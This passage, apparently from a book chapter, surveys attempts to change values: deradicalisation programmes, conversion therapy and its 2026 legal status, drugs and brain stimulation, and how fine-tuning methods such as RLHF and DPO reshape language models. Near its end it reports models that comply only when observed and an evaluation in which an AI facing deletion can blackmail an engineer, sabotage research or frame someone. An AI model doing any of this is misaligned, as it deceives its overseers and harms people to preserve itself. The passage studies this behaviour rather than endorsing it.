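Governments have since tried to reform convicted or captured terrorists. Researchers distinguish disengagement, in which a person stops taking part in violence, from deradicalisation, in which he also gives up the beliefs that justified it. The psychologist John Horgan interviewed people who had left violent groups and found that many had disengaged without deradicalising. They were tired, had families, or had fallen out with their leaders.

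Saudi Arabia runs one of the best-known deradicalisation programmes. Clerics debate religion with the prisoners, and the state helps released men with money, jobs and marriage, while their families share responsibility for their conduct. Saudi officials reported very high success rates, but in February 2009 the government published a list of 85 wanted militants, 11 of whom had been through the programme after their release from Guantánamo Bay.

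Low reoffending would not have proved much either. In *Overblown* (2020), Thomas Renard looked at 557 people convicted of jihadist offences in Belgium over three decades and found that fewer than 5 percent had returned to terrorism. If so few go back anyway, a programme can report a 95 percent success rate even if it had no effect.

The most careful evaluation of whether deradicalization changes beliefs comes from Sri Lanka, which detained more than 11,000 former members of the Tamil Tigers after defeating them in 2009. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber et al., 2018) compared detainees who received a full programme of education, job training and counselling with others who received very little. Support for violent struggle fell more among those who received the full programme. In a second study, released detainees expressed less extreme views than other Tamils in the same communities.

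These results are encouraging and suggest that giving people a respectable life works better than arguing with them. But the detainees answered questions about their loyalty to a defeated army while the victors held them, and even after release they had good reason to be careful. The second comparison could mean that rehabilitation had made former fighters more moderate than their neighbours, or only that the fighters had learned to be more cautious with strangers.

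The case of Usman Khan in Britain shows how badly a judgement about one person can go wrong. Khan, who had been convicted of a terrorism offence, completed a prison course meant to weaken his attachment to extremism and attended another programme after his release. In November 2019 he killed two people at a London conference on prisoner rehabilitation, which he was attending as a guest.

### Trying to change sexual orientation

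Conversion efforts are organised attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Sexual orientation is a deep motivation rather than a value, but many people tried willingly, for years, to change theirs, whereas prisoners mostly wanted to stay as they were. If pressure fails only because people resist it, conversion efforts should have worked much better than pressure on prisoners did.

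In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies of efforts to change sexual orientation, all published since 1960. Few were rigorous, and most of the better ones dated from the 1970s or earlier, when some therapists gave patients electric shocks or nausea-inducing drugs while they looked at erotic pictures. The task force concluded that lasting change was uncommon and that the treatments carried some risk of harm. Some people had learned to ignore their attractions or not to act on them, and others had stopped calling themselves gay, but their attractions mostly remained.

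The evidence that advocates of conversion therapy cited most often was a study by Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who had helped persuade his profession to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973. The study, published in 2003, was based on telephone interviews with 200 people who reported that their orientation had changed and that the change had lasted at least five years. Most said they had gone from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual. Spitzer thought many of them were telling the truth, since their accounts were detailed and often admitted that the change was incomplete.

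Critics pointed out that Spitzer had found many of his subjects through organisations that promoted such change, and that he had relied entirely on the subjects' own reports. In 2012 Spitzer accepted this criticism. He wrote that he had no way of knowing whether the reports were true, and he apologised to gay people who had spent time and energy on therapy because of his study. His subjects may not have been lying, since someone who has devoted ten years and perhaps a marriage to becoming heterosexual has strong motives to believe that it is working.

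Exodus International, the largest Christian network offering help to people who wanted to change their sexual orientation, closed in 2013 after 37 years. Its president, Alan Chambers, had already said that 99.9 percent of the people he had met through this work had not changed their orientation. He was married to a woman and still felt attracted to men.

Stanton Jones and Mark Yarhouse produced the strongest evidence that conversion efforts can work, by following people through Exodus programmes instead of asking only those who felt they had succeeded. They began with 98 people and could classify 61 after six to seven years. Of those 61, 23 percent reported a successful change to heterosexuality and another 30 percent reported living celibately without much distress. These are self-reports, more than a third of the original group is missing, and many of those who reported becoming heterosexual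 still felt some attraction to their own sex. Perhaps a few people did change. Dehlin and colleagues (2015) found much less change in a larger survey of 1,612 current and former Mormons who had experienced same-sex attraction. At least 73 percent of the men had tried to change, typically for many years, and they overwhelmingly described their efforts as useless or damaging.

The size of the harm is harder to establish. Blosnich and colleagues (2020) found that, among 1,518 gay, lesbian and bisexual adults in the United States, those who had been through conversion efforts were about twice as likely to have thought about suicide. The sociologist Paul Sullins reanalysed the data and objected that many of these suicidal thoughts came before the treatment and could have been a reason for seeking it. Researchers can't settle this with an experiment, because randomly assigning people to the treatment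 would be unethical. But a treatment with so little evidence of benefit is hard to justify even if its risks are modest.

### The law in 2026

Since 2012, many US states have banned licensed professionals from trying to change minors' sexual orientation or gender identity. The bans generally do not cover adult clients or religious counsellors. Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor who uses only conversation, challenged the state's ban as a restriction on her speech.

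In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a therapist who had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The justices held that the law, as applied to her, favoured one viewpoint over another because it allowed a counsellor to support a young client's gender transition but not to help the client reverse it. They sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that its restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Howe (2026) writes in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* that the majority strongly hinted that the ban would fail. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, argued that states may regulate a treatment that the medical profession considers ineffective and harmful, even if it consists of talk.

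The ruling neither struck down every ban nor endorsed the therapy. The Movement Advancement Project's *State Conversion Therapy Laws* (2026) lists 23 states and the District of Columbia with bans still on the books in June, plus one state that had already updated its law. Colorado's new version, in force since July 1, targets attempts to steer a minor towards a predetermined outcome, according to Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Michigan instead agreed in July to stop enforcing its ban, as Pluta reported in *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban* (2026). In August a federal court reopened a similar challenge in Washington state.

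### Why pressure produces compliance

A jailer can reward only what he can observe. If he gives cigarettes to prisoners who praise Communism, he rewards both those who have converted and those who are pretending. Pretending is usually easier than changing one's values, and a prisoner who still has his old values has a strong incentive to pretend convincingly. A terrorist before a parole board has the same incentive. Developers of language models face a similar problem with models that comply only when they appear to be under observation.

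Even close surveillance can fail to detect a feigned conversion. Inmates in Chinese prisons had no privacy in their cells and competed to expose one another's insincerity, but Schein reports that some Westerners confessed to the authorities' satisfaction and retracted their confessions as soon as they were free.

It is not much easier to tell whether willing people have changed. A man in an Exodus programme had no jailer to deceive, but he, his friends, his church and often his wife were all hoping to hear that he had changed. Some early researchers measured physical arousal to avoid relying on what patients told them. In the laboratory, some men became less aroused by pictures of men, but there was little sign that they had become attracted to women.

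A jailer can seldom risk removing the pressure on his prisoners to see what they do, but Mao tried something similar with a whole country. After years of thought reform, foreign visitors were struck by how alike everyone in China talked and behaved. Mao then invited people to speak freely in the Hundred Flowers campaign, and a burst of criticism followed. Schein takes this as a sign that thought reform had not changed people deeply. In 1957 the government began punishing the critics, and open criticism became rare again as it eventually branded more than half a million people as rightists.

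## Drugs, brain stimulation and brain injury

Drugs, electrodes and injuries sometimes change what people want within days, but it is much harder to choose what a person will want instead. They act on the brain whether or not the person is convinced of anything. Their physical effects, such as lower testosterone, also can't be faked the way a prisoner can fake agreement with his captors.

### Why physical methods are hard to aim

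Brain cells signal to one another with chemicals, and the same few chemicals do many jobs. Dopamine, for example, helps people start movements and learn which actions are worth repeating. A pill that imitates dopamine reaches cells with dopamine receptors all over the brain, so a doctor can't limit its effects to movement.

An electrode is more selective. For deep brain stimulation, surgeons run a thin wire into a chosen part of the brain and connect it to a battery-powered device in the chest, which sends pulses through it day and night. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) point out that an electrode can target a cubic millimetre of tissue, and that doctors can adjust the pulses afterwards. But a cubic millimetre still contains thousands of cells with different functions. Surgeons treating Parkinson's disease often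 aim at the subthalamic nucleus, which is about the size of a coffee bean. In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019) explain that its movement region lies right beside regions that deal with thinking and emotion. A badly placed wire or too strong a current can therefore change a patient's mood as well as his tremor.

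### Dopamine drugs and compulsive wanting

Parkinson's disease destroys the cells that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits, which leaves patients slow, stiff and shaky. Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, help many of them move more easily. The drugs also stimulate a second dopamine pathway, which is involved in motivation and reward. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) links this stimulation to the compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour that some patients develop.

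A 2010 study by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 percent had at least one of these compulsions, compared with 6.9 percent of the others. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 percent compared with 6.9 percent.

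Doctors had not chosen at random who got the drugs, so these comparisons don't prove that the drugs were responsible, but other evidence makes that hard to doubt. In *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a study of 613 Spanish patients, the risk rose with the dose. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, most of the compulsions were more common in people taking an agonist than in people who had stopped. Kubu and colleagues also report that the symptoms typically fade once doctors reduce or stop the drug. The proportion of patients affected is less certain. About 45 percent of people in the European survey reported at least one such behaviour, while *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) found estimates ranging from 2.6 to 34.8 percent.

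A retired bookkeeper who has always been careful with money might, a few months after starting the drug, be playing online slot machines at three in the morning and hiding the bank statements from his wife. His doctor only wanted to help him walk better and could not have predicted the gambling, since the same drug makes another patient shop compulsively and leaves most patients with no compulsion at all. In the Spanish study, people with compulsions were more likely to have been impulsive before they fell ill, so the drug may strengthen tendencies that were already there.

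The bookkeeper has acquired a drive, which is a push towards a particular kind of thing, such as food, sex or a win at cards. A drive can be strong whether or not the person thinks its object is important. He may still care far more about his wife's security than about winning a jackpot, and be ashamed of his gambling. If his values had changed, he would defend the gambling to her and see nothing wrong with their son taking it up. Some patients do defend such behaviour while they are on the drug, so it can be hard to tell whether a particular patient's values have changed. But a preference that covers only slot machines and ends when the drug is stopped is very different from a lasting priority across many situations.

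### Lowering testosterone

Doctors can weaken sexual desire more reliably than most other drives, because it depends heavily on testosterone. Some jurisdictions in the United States, Europe and Asia impose testosterone-lowering drugs on people who have sexually abused children, while some countries forbid this.

Landgren, Malki and colleagues tested one such drug on volunteers in *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (2020). Degarelix, a treatment for prostate cancer, lowers testosterone to the level of a castrated man within three days. The 52 men in the trial had been diagnosed with pedophilic disorder and had sought help through a Swedish telephone helpline. Half received the drug and half a placebo, and neither the men nor the psychiatrists assessing them knew which.

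The researchers scored each man's risk from 0 to 15 by adding up five parts: his attraction to children, preoccupation with sex, poor self-control, low empathy, and his own estimate of what he would do if he could not be caught. After two weeks, the average score fell from 7.4 to 4.4 with the drug and from 7.8 to 6.6 with the placebo. At ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men given the drug said they felt no attraction to minors, compared with 3 of the 26 given the placebo.

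The drug clearly reduced attraction and preoccupation with sex, but it had no detectable effect on empathy or self-control. The men's empathy scores were already fairly good, which left little room for improvement. The men had also asked for treatment, so they already cared about not harming a child, or at least about the consequences. The drug weakened a desire that conflicted with what they cared about. If a man did not care about hurting children, the drug might make him less dangerous without changing that indifference.

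The trial also has weaknesses as a guide to safety. It relied mostly on the men's own reports, and the researchers had no figures on actual abuse. The average improvement was less than the five points they had set beforehand as clinically meaningful. Two men on the drug went into hospital with suicidal thoughts, and 11 reported unwelcome effects on their sexuality, which is unsurprising because testosterone also supports desire for adults. Fifteen still wanted another injection. Longer use brings other problems. *Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders* lists bone loss as a common side effect of leuprolide, a related drug.

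### Serotonin, harm and violence

Serotonin, another of the brain's chemical messengers, may affect how much people mind causing harm. In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues asked healthy volunteers how much money they would give up to spare themselves, or a stranger, a painful electric shock. After a placebo, people paid about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. After one dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, people paid about 60 pence and 73 pence. After a dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, people did not pay more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

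Like donations, these choices are better evidence about values than most questionnaires. But the volunteers on citalopram also paid much more to protect themselves, so perhaps the drug only made shocks seem worse. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone behaved differently the following week.

Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*. For a year, they gave 630 highly impulsive Australian men with at least two convictions for violence either a placebo or sertraline, another antidepressant that acts on serotonin. Courts convicted 22.6 percent of the sertraline group and 22.5 percent of the placebo group of a new violent offence within twelve months.

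By the end of the year, only about a quarter of the men were still taking their pills regularly, so the trial could have missed a real effect. Over two years, though, 28.2 percent of the sertraline group committed a domestic violence offence, against 35.7 percent of the placebo group. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the difference was only just statistically significant. They suggest that domestic violence may depend more on heated emotion, which sertraline might calm. If so, the drug would make a man less likely to lose his temper with his wife, but he could still think he was entitled to control her.

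Something other than the pill may have helped. Men in both groups reported becoming much less impulsive, by almost exactly the same amount. They all had weekly phone calls, monthly visits from a nurse, a crisis line, and help with housing and courts. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the placebo group with men who had started a preliminary course of sertraline but never entered the main study. After adjustment for criminal record and mental health, the placebo group committed about 0.19 fewer violent offences and 0.37 fewer domestic violence offences per man over the next year. The men who dropped out may have differed in ways nobody recorded, such as how chaotic their lives were. Still, the support probably did more than the sertraline.

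### Psilocybin

Psilocybin, the psychedelic drug in magic mushrooms, has a reputation for changing people deeply. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that a high dose had increased openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, in volunteers who had a mystical experience under the drug. More than a year later, these volunteers were still more open than they had been before taking it. The finding attracted a good deal of attention because openness usually changes little in adults.

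A newer and better-controlled trial did not replicate this result. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 89 healthy people who had taken a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. Neither dose changed openness or any other personality trait more than the placebo did. About a third of the participants had tried psilocybin before, unlike the volunteers in the earlier studies, and this may explain some of the difference in results.

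Their reported values did change. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants rated how much various concerns had strengthened or weakened since the session. Twelve weeks later, the increase in concern for others was 0.38 points greater than with placebo in the low-dose group and 0.51 points greater in the high-dose group. Both groups also reported more spirituality and self-acceptance. In the low-dose group, concern with worldly achievement fell, as the circle of values predicts for people who have come to care more about others.

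This is the most direct evidence that a drug can change adults' values, and it is rather fragile. Almost anyone can tell whether they have taken psilocybin, and many people have heard that it makes you kinder. The questionnaire asked participants to judge how they had changed, so they may have repeated what they had heard. When the same participants filled in ordinary questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility before and after the session, the groups did not differ. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues mention this and call their findings tentative.

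Depressed patients change in personality after psilocybin, but they may change about as much after an ordinary antidepressant. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* reports that in a trial comparing psilocybin therapy with the antidepressant escitalopram, both groups became less anxious, less disagreeable and less impulsive within six weeks. *Catalyst for change*, a review that covers the same trial, reports no significant difference in personality change between the two treatments. Many of these patients were probably recovering from depression, which makes almost anyone more irritable.

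It is also doubtful whether anyone could choose the direction of a change produced by psilocybin. One theory is that psychedelics reduce people's confidence in what they already believe, so that new experiences count for more. There is related evidence from mice, which readily learn when young to prefer a place where they have had company, but mostly lose this ability as adults. In 2023 Romain Nardou, Gül Dölen and colleagues showed that several psychedelics restore it in adults, for about two weeks in the case of psilocybin. A drug that works like this would make a mind easier to change, but the direction of the change would depend on what happened next.

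### Personality changes after deep brain stimulation

Most people who receive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease mainly notice that they move better, but a few have changed in startling ways. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man whose stimulator made him manic. He could move with the stimulator on but had to live in a psychiatric hospital, while turning it off left him mentally competent but so disabled that he needed a nursing home. Doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it on.

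In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported the case of a man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never been especially keen on music. About six months after surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain, he heard a Johnny Cash song and soon wanted to listen only to Cash. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old records. The stimulation produced a strong and specific preference that no doctor could have produced on purpose.

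In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives said the patient had become irritable, impulsive or more selfish since the deep brain stimulation surgery. Some of these changes passed within months and others stayed.

Philosophers and ethicists had written a great deal about personality changes after deep brain stimulation (DBS) before Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles for evidence of them in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*. According to Kubu and colleagues' summary, 21 of 64 first-hand studies had identified personality changes, and only 8 gave significant evidence of them. None of the 8 had a control group. Parkinson's disease itself alters personality, and suddenly getting better after years of illness may do so too, so the stimulation may have contributed little to the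 changes.

Kubu and colleagues, who treat such patients, largely agree. They regard most of the reported changes as side effects that doctors can correct by adjusting the current. They quote a patient who had felt quite unlike themselves after an adjustment but added, "I knew it was fixable." Pugh and colleagues accept that the changes are rare but think they deserve attention whatever causes them. They also doubt that better trials will always identify the cause. If a patient's tremor returns and his new personality disappears when the current stops, either the current or the relief from tremor may have changed his personality. To tell which, researchers would need patients who had recovered just as well without electrodes, and there are hardly any.

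The cause may matter little to a patient deciding about surgery, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use electrodes to improve someone's character. If a man becomes more generous because he no longer has to struggle with a tremor all day, then stimulating the brain of a stingy man without a tremor will not make him more generous.

Deep brain stimulation does not seem to change what patients care about most. Kubu and colleagues asked patients to rank their goals before surgery and again within three months afterwards. Patients reordered the symptoms they wanted to treat, since some had improved, but they still wanted to be with their families, to work and to be useful. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients named the characteristics they most feared losing. Both the patients and their caregivers rated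 those characteristics as stronger after surgery. For *Becoming more oneself?*, Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. According to Pugh and colleagues, some felt more like themselves and others disliked certain new behaviours, but they did not think their values had changed.

This shows that surgeons can alter a brain quite strongly without disturbing the patient's priorities. The studies don't rule out that stimulation could change those priorities, because nobody was trying to change them. Relying on patients' own reports is also a problem. A pill wears off, so a person taking one regularly experiences life without it, but stimulation is usually continuous. Pugh and colleagues note that patients may therefore judge its effects, and decide whether to keep it, while under its influence.

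### Electrodes for depression and addiction

Doctors have had more success treating moods or cravings that patients want to be rid of, though the results are uneven. In 2017 Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues reported a trial of brain stimulation in 90 people with severe depression. After six months, 20 percent of those receiving stimulation had improved substantially, compared with 17 percent of those whose devices were off.

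Two later studies recorded brain activity as well as stimulating the brain. Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) treated one woman with a device that detected a pattern of activity linked to her low moods and delivered a short burst of stimulation whenever it appeared. Her depression lifted within months. Sankaraleengam Alagapan and colleagues (2023) treated ten people, nine of whom improved substantially within six months. The implants also recorded a signal that distinguished illness from stable recovery, and in one patient this signal deteriorated about a month before a relapse. Neither study had a comparison group, but the implants, unlike drugs, gave doctors a running measure from inside the brain of whether the patient was improving.

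That measure tracks depression. No one has found a similar signal for fairness or cruelty, and it is not obvious what researchers would record to find one. They could identify the depression signal because patients could say how they felt and had no reason to lie.

Work on addiction is at an earlier stage. In 2023 Patrick Bach and colleagues reported a trial of stimulation for alcohol addiction in 12 patients. The stimulation did not significantly delay their return to drinking, the trial's main outcome, but patients receiving it craved alcohol less and spent more days sober. In a 2025 study by Ali Rezai and colleagues, eight people addicted to opioids had a single session of focused ultrasound, which reaches deep into the brain without surgery. Their cravings fell by about 90 percent and were still low three months later. The study had no comparison group, so the patients' hope of improving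 may account for some of the drop. In both studies the patients already wanted to stop, so the treatment was helping them act on an existing priority.

### A tumour that came back

In 2003, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher who had begun collecting child pornography and then made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He had liked adult pornography since his teens but reported no earlier attraction to children. A court convicted him and sent him to a treatment programme, which expelled him for propositioning the staff. The evening before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found an egg-sized tumour pressing on the front of his brain, just above the eyes.

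Surgeons removed the tumour and the man's urges disappeared. He completed a treatment programme and went home. Several months later the headaches returned, and he was secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had grown back. Surgeons removed it again, and the urges went away.

One patient proves little about brains in general, but the sequence of events makes coincidence unlikely. The tumour seems to have released a desire, weakened the man's ability to resist one, or both, rather than given him new principles. He knew throughout that what he was doing was wrong, and he had tried to hide it. Removing the tumour worked so well because he already had a decent man's habits and priorities, and the surgeons only had to take away what was interfering with them. Surgery could not do the same for a man who has been callous since childhood, because he has no earlier decent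 character to restore.

Most brain injuries are also permanent, and studying them hasn't identified a single brain region responsible for morality. Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) examined 17 cases in which people began committing crimes after brain damage. The damage was in many different places, but all of these places were connected to the same wider network.

### Switching attack and care on and off in mice

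Drugs and electrodes affect many kinds of cell at once. Researchers can target one type with optogenetics, which they use mainly on animals. A virus carries a gene into the brain, where it makes the chosen type of cell produce a light-sensitive protein. Light from a thin fibre can then turn those cells on or off without affecting their neighbours.

In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that governs many basic drives. When the light came on, male mice attacked females and castrated males, which they normally leave alone, and even an inflated rubber glove. Hyosang Lee and colleagues (2014) narrowed the effect down to cells that respond to oestrogen. Weak light tended to make the mice mount one another, and stronger light made them attack. Switching the same cells off during a fight could stop it.

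Other cells have nearly the opposite effect. A male mouse that has never fathered young will usually attack pups. In 2014, when Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a group of cells near the front of the hypothalamus in males like these, the mice stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead. When the researchers destroyed these cells, even mothers took worse care of their young. Johannes Kohl and colleagues (2018) traced where the cells send their signals. One branch controlled grooming, and another affected how hard a mouse would work to reach a pup.

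With access like this, researchers can make an animal that kills pups care for them within seconds, without sedating it or damaging much else, and they can repeat the experiment as often as they like. The change lasts about as long as the light is on, because the light alters the cells' activity but not their connections. Steering a neural network, which means adding to its internal activity while it runs, is similar in that respect.

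The nearest human equivalent is much cruder. Surgeons have placed electrodes in another part of the hypothalamus in a small number of people, many with severe intellectual disabilities, whose violence nothing else had controlled. Most became less aggressive. The treatment makes outbursts rarer or weaker, but it does not instill an opinion about when violence is justified.

### Changing a drive and choosing a value

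The methods do unevenly on the five requirements for changing a value on purpose:

| Method | Measurable target | Access to the mechanism | Signal for direction | Lasting change | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine agonists | Compulsions, which nobody intended | Receptors across the brain | None | Mostly while taken | Debts, broken marriages |
| Degarelix | Sexual desire, by self-report | One hormone | Blood tests, for the hormone only | At least 10 weeks | Lost desire, suicidal thoughts in two men |
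| Sertraline | Convictions for violence | Serotonin across the brain | None | No overall effect to last | Few serious problems |
| Psilocybin | Values, by self-report | Receptors across the brain | None | 12 weeks, by self-report | Little in healthy volunteers |
| Deep brain stimulation | Symptoms and cravings | A small region of mixed cells | Recordings, for depression only | Mostly while the current is on | Surgical risks, some mood changes |
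| Removing a tumour | The patient's earlier conduct | The tumour | None needed | Until it regrew | Surgical risks |
| Light-controlled cells in mice | Visible behaviour | One type of cell | Trial and error | While the light is on | Little, apart from the implant |

Greater precision has not brought researchers much closer to changing values. Attack, sex and care of the young are ancient, evolved drives, and the cells that control them are in much the same place in every mouse. Researchers therefore know where to aim, and what they learn from one animal works on the next. A person's honesty depends on what he has learned about promises, property, other people's feelings and his own reputation. That learning is spread over an enormous number of connections, probably arranged differently in each brain, so there may be no specific group of cells that researchers could target to change a person's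 honesty.

Drives may still matter to values. Human concern for strangers may have grown out of the drive to care for the young, and someone who feels no tenderness towards anybody is unlikely to rank other people's welfare very high. A psychopathic man may lack this drive. If doctors could safely strengthen it, he might for the first time have a reason of his own to learn which actions make other people suffer.

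But strengthening a drive would be only a small part of changing someone's values. A father's tenderness towards his children can make him generous to everyone's children, or it can make him cheat the neighbours to give his own a better start. Which he does depends on how he learns to weigh his children against other people's, and no one has yet used a drug, electrode or beam of light to teach that. An emulated brain might have digital versions of all these treatments, with fewer side effects and an off switch, but they would have the same limitation unless engineers could also change what the person had learned.

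## How fine-tuning reshapes a network

A language model's weights hold everything it has learned, and its developers can change every one of them. Fine-tuning changes them through a short cycle of measuring and adjusting, which a computer repeats hundreds or thousands of times. The cycle is the same whether the developer wants the model to write better code or to care more about animals.

### A single update

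Suppose a user tells a model that a cashier has handed over $20 too much in change, and the model recommends returning the money only 20 percent of the time. To change this, a developer would:

1. Collect examples of good answers, or pairs of answers with a note of which is better.
2. Choose a loss, which is a formula that gives a high number when the model does badly on the examples and a low number when it does well.
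3. Compute the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up.
4. Move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Test the model on new questions, then either continue or reload the old weights and try something else.

In symbols, the fourth step is:

θ becomes θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The step size, η, sets how far the weights move. The gradient points towards a higher loss, so the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way.

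Real models have billions of weights, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. Let θ be the model's score for "return the money" minus its score for "keep it". The logistic function, σ, turns this difference into the probability *p* that the model gives the wanted answer:

*p* = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

When the model gives the wanted answer with probability *p* = 0.20, θ is −1.39. The logistic loss, −log *p*, would reach zero only if the model always gave the wanted answer. Its gradient with respect to θ is −(1 − *p*), so with a step size of 1, each update adds 1 − *p* to θ.

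| | θ | Probability of the wanted answer | Loss | Next change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.39 | 0.20 | 1.61 | +0.80 |
| After one update | −0.59 | 0.36 | 1.03 | +0.64 |
| After two | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.67 | +0.49 |
| After three | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.46 | +0.37 |

The changes shrink as the model improves. In a real network the score difference depends on all the weights together, and training changes each one in proportion to its effect on the loss. Developers also take much smaller steps, because the gradient is accurate only near the weights at which they computed it.

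Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through the network from the loss. It takes only about twice as much computing as running the model once. Without it, a developer would have to nudge each weight separately and rerun the model each time, billions of times for a single update. The surgeon who could adjust any connection in a thief's brain had no gradient to guide the changes. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose makes a similar comparison with parents, who can reward and punish a child but can't guarantee that the child will change as they intended.

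Developers often save money by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of extra ones, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

### Learning from examples and from comparisons

The simplest form of fine-tuning gives the model good answers to imitate. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the next token in the example. Imitation works well if someone can write the answers, but people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

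Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn raw text predictors into usable assistants, was for some years the standard way to train language models on people's comparisons of their answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its three phases. Developers first fine-tuned the model on example answers. They then had people compare pairs of its answers, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which one people would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the developers adjusted the language model to score higher. They subtracted a penalty from the score if the language model drifted far from where it had started, because the reward model was reliable only on answers like those it had seen. The procedure worked but was complicated and often unstable.

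Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the reward model. For any system of rewards, they could write down the model that best balances earning rewards against staying close to the original. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β sets how much staying close matters, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same formula also works in reverse. If training has made an answer more likely than it used to be, the size of the increase shows how much reward the model is in effect assigning to that answer. The rescaling is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. That leaves a loss that needs only the language model and a frozen copy of it:

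L = −log σ( β log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] )

The terms mean:

- *w* is the answer that people preferred and *l* the one they rejected.
- π(w) is the probability that the model now gives to the preferred answer, and π_ref(w) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. Their ratio is above 1 if training has made the answer more likely.
- The logarithm turns each ratio into a score, which is zero if nothing has changed.
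- The subtraction shows whether training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one.
- β sets how soon the model has moved far enough. A small β allows it to drift further from the copy.
- σ and −log do the same job as in the example of the cashier.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1, and further training changes the model little. When β is 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.63, so the model keeps changing. Dividing by the frozen copy's probabilities therefore limits drift within the loss itself, whereas the older method used a separate penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also explains.

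The updates are largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. With the weighting, their method matched or beat the older one at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues, on models with up to 6 billion weights.

This loss records only which answers people chose, not whether those answers were honest, so if raters reward answers that merely sound honest, training will favour those too. A jailer who gives cigarettes to everyone who praises Communism likewise rewards prisoners who don't believe in it. The developer has the advantage that each update changes the weights that produced the answer, whereas the jailer can only hope the cigarettes affect the prisoner's convictions.

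### From written principles to training data

Developers increasingly start from a written description of the character they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which is about 20,000 words long, sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it both when training on examples and in reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec.

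Gradient descent can't act on a principle directly, so someone has to turn the principle into text to imitate or answers to compare. Language models now do much of this work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) divided Anthropic's constitution into sections and had a Claude model invent situations in which a user needs advice about a difficult ethical problem. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around someone's oversight. Claude wrote the user's message, revised it and answered it. It then rewrote the answer using the relevant section of the constitution, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the finished conversations.

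Researchers tested the result on a different kind of fictional dilemma, in which the AI itself is tempted. In one, an AI working for a company learns from emails that it is about to be wiped and that the man responsible is having an affair. It can blackmail him, accept the decision or object openly. In the others, the AI can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, took the harmful option 22 percent of the time on average.

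| Extra training data | Approximate amount | Harmful choices |
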